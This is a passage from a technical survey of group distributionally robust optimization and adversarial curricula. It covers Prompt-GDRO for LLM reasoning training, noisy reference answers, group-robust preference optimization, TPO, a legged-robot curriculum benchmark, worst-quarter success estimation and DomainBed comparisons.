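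Pass@8 is also an average over test problems, so it doesn't show whether the worst group improved. Only a small test on the MATH benchmark measured worst-group performance. Single-attempt accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO's scoring rule. The simpler adversary concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO's spread its weight over about 24. Both counts exceed ten, so these groups can't be the ten success bins, and the test supports the weighting rule more than the moving groups.

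### Which problems got the weight

Later in training, the adversary's weight shifted toward bins 6 to 8. The paper is inconsistent about whether these bins contain hard or easy problems. By definition, bin 0 contains the problems the model solves least often, but one caption describes bin 0 as "solved tasks" and another treats the highest bins as the hardest.

The training records support this definition. The 1.7B model still had about 45% of its problems in bin 0 after 605 steps, while the 8B model had almost none there by step 430 and had most of its problems in bins 8 and 9. If bin 0 contained solved problems, the 1.7B model would have solved more than the 8B model, and the 8B model would have become worse with training.

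The adversary therefore favored problems that the model usually solves at least once in eight attempts, though these can still be difficult. The table converts the bins into single-attempt success rates, assuming that every attempt at a problem has the same chance of success. The last column gives the chance that four attempts, the usual number in training, include both correct and wrong answers.

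| Bin | At least one success in eight | Success per attempt | Mixed results in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 10% | under 1.3% | under 5% |
| 3 | 30–40% | 4–6% | 16–23% |
| 6 to 8 | 60–90% | 11–25% | 37–68% |
| 9 | 90–100% | 25–100% | 0–88% |

Giving more weight to bin 0 would have had little effect, because at least 95% of visits to its problems produce only zero advantages. The problems in bins 6 to 8 are hard but often give the model something to learn from. Their learnability is between about 0.10 and 0.19, out of a possible 0.25.

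Panaganti and colleagues also argue that the adversary stays ahead of the model. They subtract the average bin number of the problems from that of the adversary's weights. The difference was large at first and shrank as the model improved. But equal weights on all ten bins would also make the difference shrink, because their average stays in the middle while the problems move up. The 8B model is better evidence. Its difference ended only slightly below zero although most problems were in the top two bins, so the weights must have moved up too.

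### What the adversary's loss measures

The loss in step 1 is not the failure rate. For a problem x with n attempts, it is

$$\ell(x)=-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathcal J_j+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Here 𝒥ⱼ is the GRPO objective for attempt j, and the second term penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. Before the model has changed on the current batch, 𝒥ⱼ equals the advantage Aⱼ. The advantages for one problem always sum to zero, as in the example with one advantage of 1.73 and three of −0.58. The loss is therefore the same whether the model never solves a problem, solves it a quarter of the time or always solves it, apart from the penalty, whose coefficient β is only 0.001.

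As the model learns from the batch, the loss on problems with mixed results falls below zero because the better attempts become more likely. GRPO's clipping reduces this effect by limiting how much a single update can change the model. The loss stays at zero both for problems the model always fails and for problems it always solves, so it still doesn't separate the hardest problems from the easiest.

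If the software follows the published formulas, the adversary weights bins mostly by how far the model has moved, and the frequency correction magnifies this effect in rare bins. A score based on failures would have favored bin 0. Prompt-GDRO thus uses group DRO's update, but its loss does not identify the worst group. DoReMi similarly uses the update without a true measure of regret.

Panaganti and colleagues show that their weights correspond to a smoothed worst-group loss like NCC's. This result is not very reassuring here, because the smoothing can add as much as log(10)/0.65, or about 3.5, which is twice the largest advantage possible with four attempts.

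*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven RL for LLM Reasoning*, the conference version of the paper, describes the target both as "persistently difficult groups" and as the model's "reasoning frontier". The weights fit the second description better, so the gains are evidence for concentrating on hard problems that the model sometimes solves, not for optimizing the worst group. Showing that the adversary matters would require comparing it with fixed extra weight on those problems, or with sampling by learnability.

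### Hardest or most informative

GRPO already favors problems of intermediate difficulty. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, the size of a problem's update follows the standard deviation of its rewards. With k correct answers among n attempts scored 0 or 1, this is

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(n-k)}}{n},$$

which is the square root of the learnability estimated from those attempts. Prompt-GDRO's weights multiply this built-in preference.

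Researchers disagree about whether to strengthen the emphasis on problems whose rewards vary between attempts. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) warns that this emphasis can leave the model stuck on hard problems, and proposes giving extra weight to problems with low success rates. That weighting is closer to the aim of group DRO, although it can't help with a problem until at least one attempt succeeds. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) instead strengthens the emphasis by training a predictor to choose problems whose rewards are likely to vary.

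*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives some support for training on problems of intermediate difficulty. Training on medium problems strengthened internal features associated with both calculation and multi-step reasoning. Training on hard problems strengthened features associated with complex logic but weakened those associated with calculation.

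A schedule based on difficulty doesn't always help. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent significant difference between uniform sampling and an easy-to-hard curriculum on deductive reasoning, and hard-to-easy orders gave similar results. Those schedules used fixed difficulty levels, so the results don't rule out a benefit from adapting to the model's current success rate. Testing for that benefit calls for a controlled comparison like the one in *DataFlex-RL* (2026), which tests selection and reweighting with the same models, data, number of attempts and random seeds.

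### Dividing up the attempts

Rollout-GDRO gives some bins more attempts per problem without changing the problems' weights. It assigns each bin between 2 and 12 attempts per problem, but the average over all problems must stay at 4. A penalty on attempts rises when the average is above 4 and falls when it is below.

The supporting theory is a standard result about sampling. If v_b measures how noisy the updates from bin b are, then for a fixed total number of attempts, the total noise is lowest when each bin's number of attempts is proportional to the square root of v_b. Suppose 8 attempts are divided between two equally common bins with noise levels of 1 and 9. The best split is 2 attempts on the first and 6 on the second, which lowers the average noise to 1, compared with 1.25 for an even split.

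Panaganti and colleagues also call this second controller an adversary, but its stated objective is to lower the same training loss that the model lowers, and they describe it in their theory as reducing noise in the model's updates. It is better understood as a method for allocating computation than as an adversary. *PAIR* (2026) lists several related methods, including one that directly minimizes the variance of the updates.

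The reallocation lowered an estimate of the noise by 37.1%, 22.6% and 33.4% for the three models, compared with four attempts on every problem. But the paper overstates how uneven the allocation was. It reports that over 80% of the 4B model's budget went to bins that held less than 20% of the problems. With an average of 4 attempts per problem and a maximum of 12, a fifth of the problems could use at most 60% of the budget. The reported figure probably adds up the attempts per problem in each bin without accounting for the number of problems in the bin. The paper also mentions up to ten times as many attempts as under uniform allocation, but the limit of 12 allows only three times as many.

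### Problems with wrong reference answers

A problem with a wrong reference answer corresponds to a mislabeled photograph. If the model never gives that wrong answer, the problem stays in bin 0 and has no effect. Bin 0 therefore mixes faulty problems with ones that are merely too hard, just as an unsolvable maze looks the same to an agent as one it hasn't solved.

The risk begins when an attempt happens to match the wrong answer. If one of four attempts matches, it gets an advantage of 1.73, and any correct solutions get −0.58. A single match among 12 attempts would get 3.3. *Beyond Variance* (2026) notes that GRPO's normalization amplifies rare successes in this way, which helps when the success is real. As the model learns to repeat the wrong answer, its recorded success rate rises, and the problem can move into bins 6 to 8, where the adversary gives it more weight.

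Panaganti and colleagues list reward noise as an open issue but didn't test it. Reward noise can do a lot of damage under GRPO alone. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reexamined earlier claims that models learn well even from entirely wrong reference answers. They found that at least 16% of the answers in one dataset of supposedly wrong answers were correct. They removed these and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy was 8.5 to 10% lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than after training that rewarded only the answer's format.

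The wrong answers in that dataset were the model's own earlier mistakes, so they were easy to match, and the average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct answers. Using random numbers as reference answers did even more harm, with accuracy falling 6.7 to 27.8% below that of the untrained model. Because random numbers are hard to match, this result suggests that occasional chance matches can do serious damage when they are the only signal.

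Smaller numbers of errors did less harm, and accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong. With 50% wrong, DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards problems on which all attempts get the same score, did about as well as plain GRPO. DAPO still keeps a problem with a wrong reference answer if some, but not all, of the model's attempts match that answer. Real datasets can contain many errors. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 tasks from a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and training on the uncorrected tasks lowered accuracy by 5 to 12%.

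### Group-robust preference training

Group DRO fits more naturally into preference training, where the loss does measure the model's mistakes. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The margin m measures how much more the model favors the preferred response than a fixed reference model does, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)).

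Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, introduced a version that minimizes this loss for the group of people with the highest loss. They abbreviate their method as GRPO, but it is unrelated to the GRPO algorithm above. The prompt states which group the person belongs to, so the model can give different groups different answers.

Training draws examples from the whole dataset, so small groups come up less often. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies each loss by N/N_g, the dataset size divided by the group size, when updating both the group weights and the model. A group's average influence on the model then equals its weight. Prompt-GDRO's model update lacks this correction. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, their algorithm converges at the same rate as the original group DRO.

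The experiments used Gemma-2B, a small language model, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each country, the preferred response was the most common answer, and the rejected one was another answer chosen at random. With a squared loss in place of the DPO loss, the robust method improved both loss and accuracy on the worst group and reduced the differences between groups.

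The method gave most of the weight to the second and fifth groups, where the model was weakest before preference training. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, which had 570 and 712 questions, compared with 309 for China. If so, weighting groups by inverse size would have given China more weight than either. Ramesh and colleagues note that their method offers little advantage when groups are equally large and equally difficult.

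### TPO: three kinds of change at once

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) lets the adversary shift the proportions of the groups, move the numerical representation of each prompt a short distance, and flip a fraction ρ of the preference labels, with a separate limit on each change. The last two changes are meant to prepare the model for new wording and for people who change their minds, which reweighting groups can't do. Moving the representations resembles DRAGEN's small alterations to known environments.

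The worst case for the labels has a simple formula:

$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho\,\max(m,0).$$

The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With ρ = 0.05, the best margin is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, which corresponds to 95% confidence in the preferred response. The penalty therefore limits how much any single label can increase the margin.

Jian and Yang tested TPO on preferences built from a dataset of emotional texts, which they divided into six groups by clustering. The table gives the worst-group accuracy, in percent, of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters.

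| Method | No shift | Group shift | All three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| Group weights only | 77.3 | 76.8 | 76.1 |
| Prompt changes only | 83.8 | 80.4 | 79.7 |
| Label changes only | 78.3 | 78.0 | 76.1 |
| TPO | 85.1 | 81.7 | 79.9 |

The version with only group weights, which Jian and Yang identify with the method of Ramesh and colleagues, performed almost the same as DPO, even when only the group proportions changed. The same was true for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, where both methods had 83.4% accuracy under group shift. Most of TPO's gain on the Qwen model came from altering the prompts. Clustering may have produced groups that needed little reweighting, so group weights may still help when preferences really differ between groups.

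The label penalty gave mixed protection against deliberately corrupted data. When Jian and Yang flipped labels at random, a method designed for random flips did best. When they flipped the pairs with the clearest preferences, TPO did best at high corruption rates, but another robust method, Dr.DPO, did well at low ones.

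## Fourteen curricula on five walking robots

Several gains from adversarial training shrank once researchers gave the simpler method better settings. Group DRO lost much of its lead over ERM on Waterbirds this way, and PAIRED lost its lead over domain randomization in mazes. To measure what the adversary contributes, a comparison has to vary only the choice of levels. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) came close to this with simulated four-legged robots in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* They trained five robots with 14 curricula and ran each combination five times, for 350 runs in total. For each robot, every curriculum trained the same PPO agent for the same number of simulated steps.

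### Terrain described by eight numbers

A level is a patch of ground that eight numbers and a random seed determine. The numbers set the slope (from 20° downhill to 18° uphill), the height and width of stairs, the height and spacing of bumps, the width of gaps, and the height and size of blocks. A ninth number, the difficulty d, shrinks a level toward flat ground:

$$\theta_d=\theta_{\text{flat}}+d\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{flat}}).$$

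A level with a 16° slope and 4 cm stairs at full difficulty (d = 1) has a 4° slope and 1 cm stairs at d = 0.25. All lengths scale with the robot's size.

The robots are Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and W01-TEK from Wrocław University of Science and Technology. Each robot must walk at a commanded speed with no view of the ground ahead. An attempt succeeds if the robot doesn't fall and finishes at least a set distance from its starting point.

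The table lists the eight main methods. The other six are variants of ACCEL and PAIRED.

| Method | New levels | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomization | Full difficulty | Nothing |
| Easy randomization | d = 0.1 | Nothing |
| Mixed randomization | Random d from 0 to 1 | Nothing |
| Terrain curriculum | Random d from 0 to 0.5 | Difficulty follows success |
| Robust PLR | Full difficulty | Replays levels with high positive value loss |
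| SFL | Full difficulty | Replays levels with high learnability |
| ACCEL | d = 0.1 | Replays and edits levels with high positive value loss |
| PAIRED | Learned generator | Generator seeks high estimated regret |

Easy and mixed randomization are the controls. They give the agent gentler ground without selecting anything.

The terrain curriculum adapts standard practice in legged robotics. It keeps the same 256 terrains for the whole run and changes only their difficulty, in steps of 0.1. In each round, 32 copies of the robot attempt each terrain. If at least half succeed, the terrain becomes one step harder. If the robots cover less than half the commanded distance on average, it becomes one step easier. A terrain that passes the top step restarts at a random step. The method adjusts to the agent's performance but never ranks terrains against each other. It tends to keep each terrain near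 the difficulty at which the agent succeeds half the time, where learnability is highest.

### Success rates on familiar and held-out ground

Gilewicz and colleagues tested every agent on random levels at d = 0.25, d = 0.5 and full difficulty. They also tested on a held-out set of structured terrains, such as regular staircases, trenches and waves. Four test sets and five robots give 20 comparisons. In each, the top group contains the method with the highest average success and every method that was not significantly worse.

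The terrain curriculum was in 13 top groups, ACCEL in 11, mixed randomization in 7 and PAIRED in 1. Uniform randomization and robust PLR were in none, and no method was in all of them.

These counts are a rough measure, because a method can enter a top group when its results vary widely. On W01-TEK at d = 0.25, one PAIRED variant counts as a top method with an average of 70.3% and a standard deviation of 26.4 points, while easy randomization, with an average of 90.2% and a deviation of 0.7, does not. Still, average ranks across the robots give similar results. ACCEL and the terrain curriculum tied for first at d = 0.25 and came first and second on the held-out terrain, where uniform randomization came last.

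The table gives the success rates for Go1, in percent.

| Method | Random, d = 0.25 | Random, full difficulty | Held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomization | 34.9 | 3.9 | 30.2 |
| Easy randomization | 61.6 | 13.2 | 38.6 |
| Mixed randomization | 61.2 | 15.8 | 42.5 |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3 | 19.1 | 45.8 |
| Robust PLR | 45.9 | 8.3 | 38.3 |
| SFL | 45.1 | 10.3 | 40.5 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 16.0 | 45.1 |
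| PAIRED | 28.9 | 4.1 | 37.3 |

Easy randomization beat ACCEL by 7.9 points at d = 0.25 but trailed it by 6.5 on the held-out terrain. PAIRED was six points behind uniform randomization on the random levels but seven ahead on the held-out ones. The reversal was even larger on Barkour, where SFL solved only 31.1% of the random levels, about half as many as the terrain curriculum, but had the best held-out result, 45.2%.

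The agents' training terrain probably explains part of the reversal. At d = 0.1, slopes never exceed 2° and stairs never exceed 0.8 cm, while the held-out terrain has slopes of up to 20° and stairs of up to 8 cm. Go1's scores are also capped at about 70%, because some commands make the robot turn so much that it couldn't cover the required distance even if it walked perfectly. Easy randomization already scored 61.6%, so selection had little room to improve on it.

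Most of these patterns did not hold for Spot. All 14 methods solved between 14.1% and 17.9% of its random levels at d = 0.25. The version of PAIRED in which the two agents imitate each other did best on Spot's held-out terrain, with 23.2%, but almost never succeeded on Go2.

### How much the easy start explains

Uniform randomization was at a disadvantage on four of the five robots. Gilewicz and colleagues chose the terrain ranges using the fifth, W01-TEK, so that random levels would be neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable for it. On Go2, Barkour and Spot, no method solved more than 5% of the levels at full difficulty, and on Go1 the best method solved 19%. An agent that trains only on such levels fails nearly all the time. On W01-TEK, uniform randomization solved 84.5% of the levels at d = 0.25, compared with 91.2% for the best method.

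On Go1, easy randomization beat uniform randomization even at full difficulty, so its success was not due only to the similarity between its training levels and the test at d = 0.25. It solved 13.2% of the full-difficulty levels without ever training at that difficulty, while uniform randomization trained on exactly that distribution and solved 3.9%. If both agents had found the best policy for their own training levels, uniform randomization would have scored higher. The easy levels therefore helped the agent learn to walk at all, much as a small uncertainty set helped the robots trained with DR-SPCRL.

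The next table separates this effect from the effect of selection. Each entry is a difference between average success rates, in percentage points. "Easy start" is easy randomization minus uniform randomization. "Selection" is robust PLR minus uniform randomization, since both draw the same levels. "Selection and editing" is ACCEL minus easy randomization.

| Robot | Easy start, d = 0.25 | Easy start, held-out | Selection, d = 0.25 | Selection, held-out | Selection and editing, d = 0.25 | Selection and editing, held-out |
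|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | +5.7 | +2.9 | +2.4 | +2.6 | +0.3 | +2.1 |
| Go1 | +26.7 | +8.4 | +11.0 | +8.1 | −7.9 | +6.5 |
| Go2 | +13.2 | +3.4 | +3.7 | +3.7 | −5.4 | +9.6 |
| Barkour | +38.6 | +6.0 | +12.6 | +14.7 | −4.8 | +10.0 |
| Spot | −0.8 | −1.9 | −0.6 | +0.3 | +3.3 | +9.1 |

At d = 0.25, the easy start helped far more than selection on every robot except Spot, where neither helped. Selection alone gave a significant improvement on Go1 and Barkour, even though robust PLR spends about a fifth of its steps scoring levels instead of learning from them. Some of that improvement may also come from easier training. Positive value loss tends to favor levels where the agent already does fairly well, so on terrain this hard it may select gentler levels.

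ACCEL's advantage on held-out terrain is harder to interpret. Its edits can make a level steadily harder, whereas easy randomization never goes beyond d = 0.1, so ACCEL's agents may have practiced on a wider range of ground. Mixed randomization is a fairer comparison because it covers the whole range without selection. ACCEL beat it on held-out terrain by 2.6 to 6.0 points on four robots and trailed by one point on W01-TEK. Selection and editing seem to help, but less than the comparison with easy randomization suggests. The terrain curriculum, which uses no buffer or score, did better than ACCEL on three of the five robots.

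A poor score for ranking levels can also cancel the benefit of starting with easy ones. One PAIRED variant begins with the same easy levels as ACCEL and edits them the same way, but ranks them by the difference between two agents' returns. On Barkour at d = 0.25, it solved 25.4% of the levels, while ACCEL solved 54.7%. Mediratta and colleagues had seen the same weakness of this score in mazes.

These results apply to one learning algorithm and one training budget. Success on Go1 and Barkour was still rising when training ended, so a longer run could change the curricula's ranking. The benchmark also only approximates SFL, because it uses robust PLR's buffer instead of SFL's own sampling procedure.

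### Bad luck in the worst quarter

Gilewicz and colleagues also measured success on the worst 25% of levels, a form of CVaR. As in the test by Rutherford and colleagues, this requires separate episodes for identifying the worst levels and for measuring success on them. Using the same episodes for both underestimates success, because the agent was just unlucky on some of those levels. The error can be large even if all levels are equally hard.

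Suppose there are 2,000 levels and the agent has exactly a 50% chance on each attempt at any of them. With four attempts per level, it will fail all four on about 125 levels and succeed exactly once on about 500. The apparent worst quarter therefore consists of the 125 levels with no successes and 375 of those with one, and its average is

$$\frac{125\times 0+375\times 0.25}{500}\approx 0.19.$$

The true figure is 0.5.

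The researchers' remedy was cross-fitting. They ran two separate sets of four episodes on every level, picked the worst quarter of levels using one set, and measured success on those levels with the other. They then swapped the sets and averaged the results. Bad luck in one set doesn't affect the other, so measured success on the selected levels returns to its true average. In a simulation of the example, the cross-fitted estimate was 0.49.

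Cross-fitting removes the bias in measuring the selected levels, but it doesn't prevent the wrong levels from being selected. Suppose a quarter of the levels have a true success rate of 0.25 and the rest have 0.75. With four episodes per level, about 23% of the levels in the apparent worst quarter actually have the higher rate. The true worst-quarter average is 0.25, but measuring on the episodes used for selection gives 0.20 and measuring on fresh ones gives 0.37. A cross-fitted CVaR can therefore make an agent look more robust than it is. Only more episodes per level fix this. With 32, both estimates would be almost exactly 0.25.

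On W01-TEK, a few episodes were not enough to identify the hardest levels at d = 0.25. Levels that looked hard in one set of episodes were no harder in the other, and uniform randomization succeeded on 84.5% of all levels and 84.6% of the supposed worst quarter. The same agents failed on 12.7% of attempts on flat ground, so most of their failures probably had little to do with the terrain. At full difficulty, where levels differ much more, the success rate was 36.0% overall and 16.0% in the worst quarter.

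An adversary that chooses levels during training has the same problem, because it also selects extreme values from noisy estimates, and the errors it selects get larger as it searches more levels. Training in this benchmark uses 32 attempts per level. Even with that many, if 2,000 levels all had a true success rate of 0.5, the apparent worst quarter would average only about 0.39. An adversary that relied on these estimates would give extra weight to levels that are no harder than the others, and would report a worst-case success rate that is too low.

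The damage to training is usually milder than the error in the measurement. If the levels are equally hard, concentrating on the unlucky ones amounts to random sampling. Replay methods also re-estimate a level's score each time the agent trains on it, so a chance error in the first estimate doesn't last. The terrain curriculum limits the effect further because a misleading result moves one terrain by only one step. PAIRED is more exposed to this error because its regret estimate uses the antagonist's best attempt. In this benchmark every attempt has its own commanded speed, so the best of 32 attempts may reflect an easy command as much as skill.

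Group DRO over a few large groups largely avoids the problem, because averaging over thousands of examples leaves little noise. The problem is worst for DRO over individual examples, as with the COMPAS data, because each label is a single draw. A simulator can rerun a level to check, but a dataset rarely contains a second draw of the same label.

### The supervised record since DomainBed

Supervised learning had its own large comparison under equal conditions six years earlier. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark for training models on several kinds of data and testing them on a new kind. A model might be trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, for example, and tested on sketches. They compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, tried 20 random settings for each and repeated the whole study three times,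 training 45,900 networks in total.

No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point on average. The table shows the average percent accuracy of ERM and group DRO under three ways of choosing the settings.

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 65.5 |
| A training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 61.8 |
| The test domain itself | 68.9 | 68.4 |

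Most of the gap in the first row comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where ERM had 41.2% and group DRO 33.7%. On the other six, ERM averaged 71.3% and group DRO 70.9%. The method for choosing settings mattered more than the algorithm. It changed ERM's average by up to five points, whereas the nine algorithms in the first comparison were within two points of each other. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that their ERM beat the best published results on four standard datasets, which they credit to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning.

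Later results with the same protocol look similar. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports averages of 63.3% for ERM and 60.9% for group DRO on five datasets. Group DRO also scored lower on DomainNet's hardest domain, quick drawings, with 9.3% against ERM's 12.2%, so it did not protect the worst case either. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows some improvement from newer methods. On four datasets, SAGM averaged 61.9%, compared with 59.8% for ERM on the same network. But ERM also reached 61.9% with a different network.

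However, DomainBed is not a fair test of group DRO's guarantee, because the guarantee covers mixtures of the groups in the training data and a new domain is not such a mixture. Zhai makes the same distinction between domain generalization, where the test data may contain things absent from training, and subpopulation shift, where only the proportions change.

Robust training does better in recent studies that test on known groups. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), ERM's accuracy on the worst group was close to zero. DRO without groups sometimes did even worse, and group DRO partly solved the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO improved biased models fairly consistently on training sets of about 800 examples, but it took longer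 to train and could lower accuracy on the majority groups. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84%, while the robust methods' averages ranged from 63% to 95%. Those methods included simple balancing as well as group DRO, so the gains don't show that an adversary is necessary.

The robots' held-out terrain falls between a new domain and a new mixture. It has stairs and slopes, as in training, but some of its upward stairs are 8 cm high, compared with a maximum of 5 cm in training, and its widest trenches are more than three times as wide as any training gap. Practicing on hard versions of a feature gives an agent some preparation for harder ones, in a way that giving extra weight to paintings does not prepare a model for sketches. This may be why selection helped on held-out terrain while group DRO did not help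 on new image domains.
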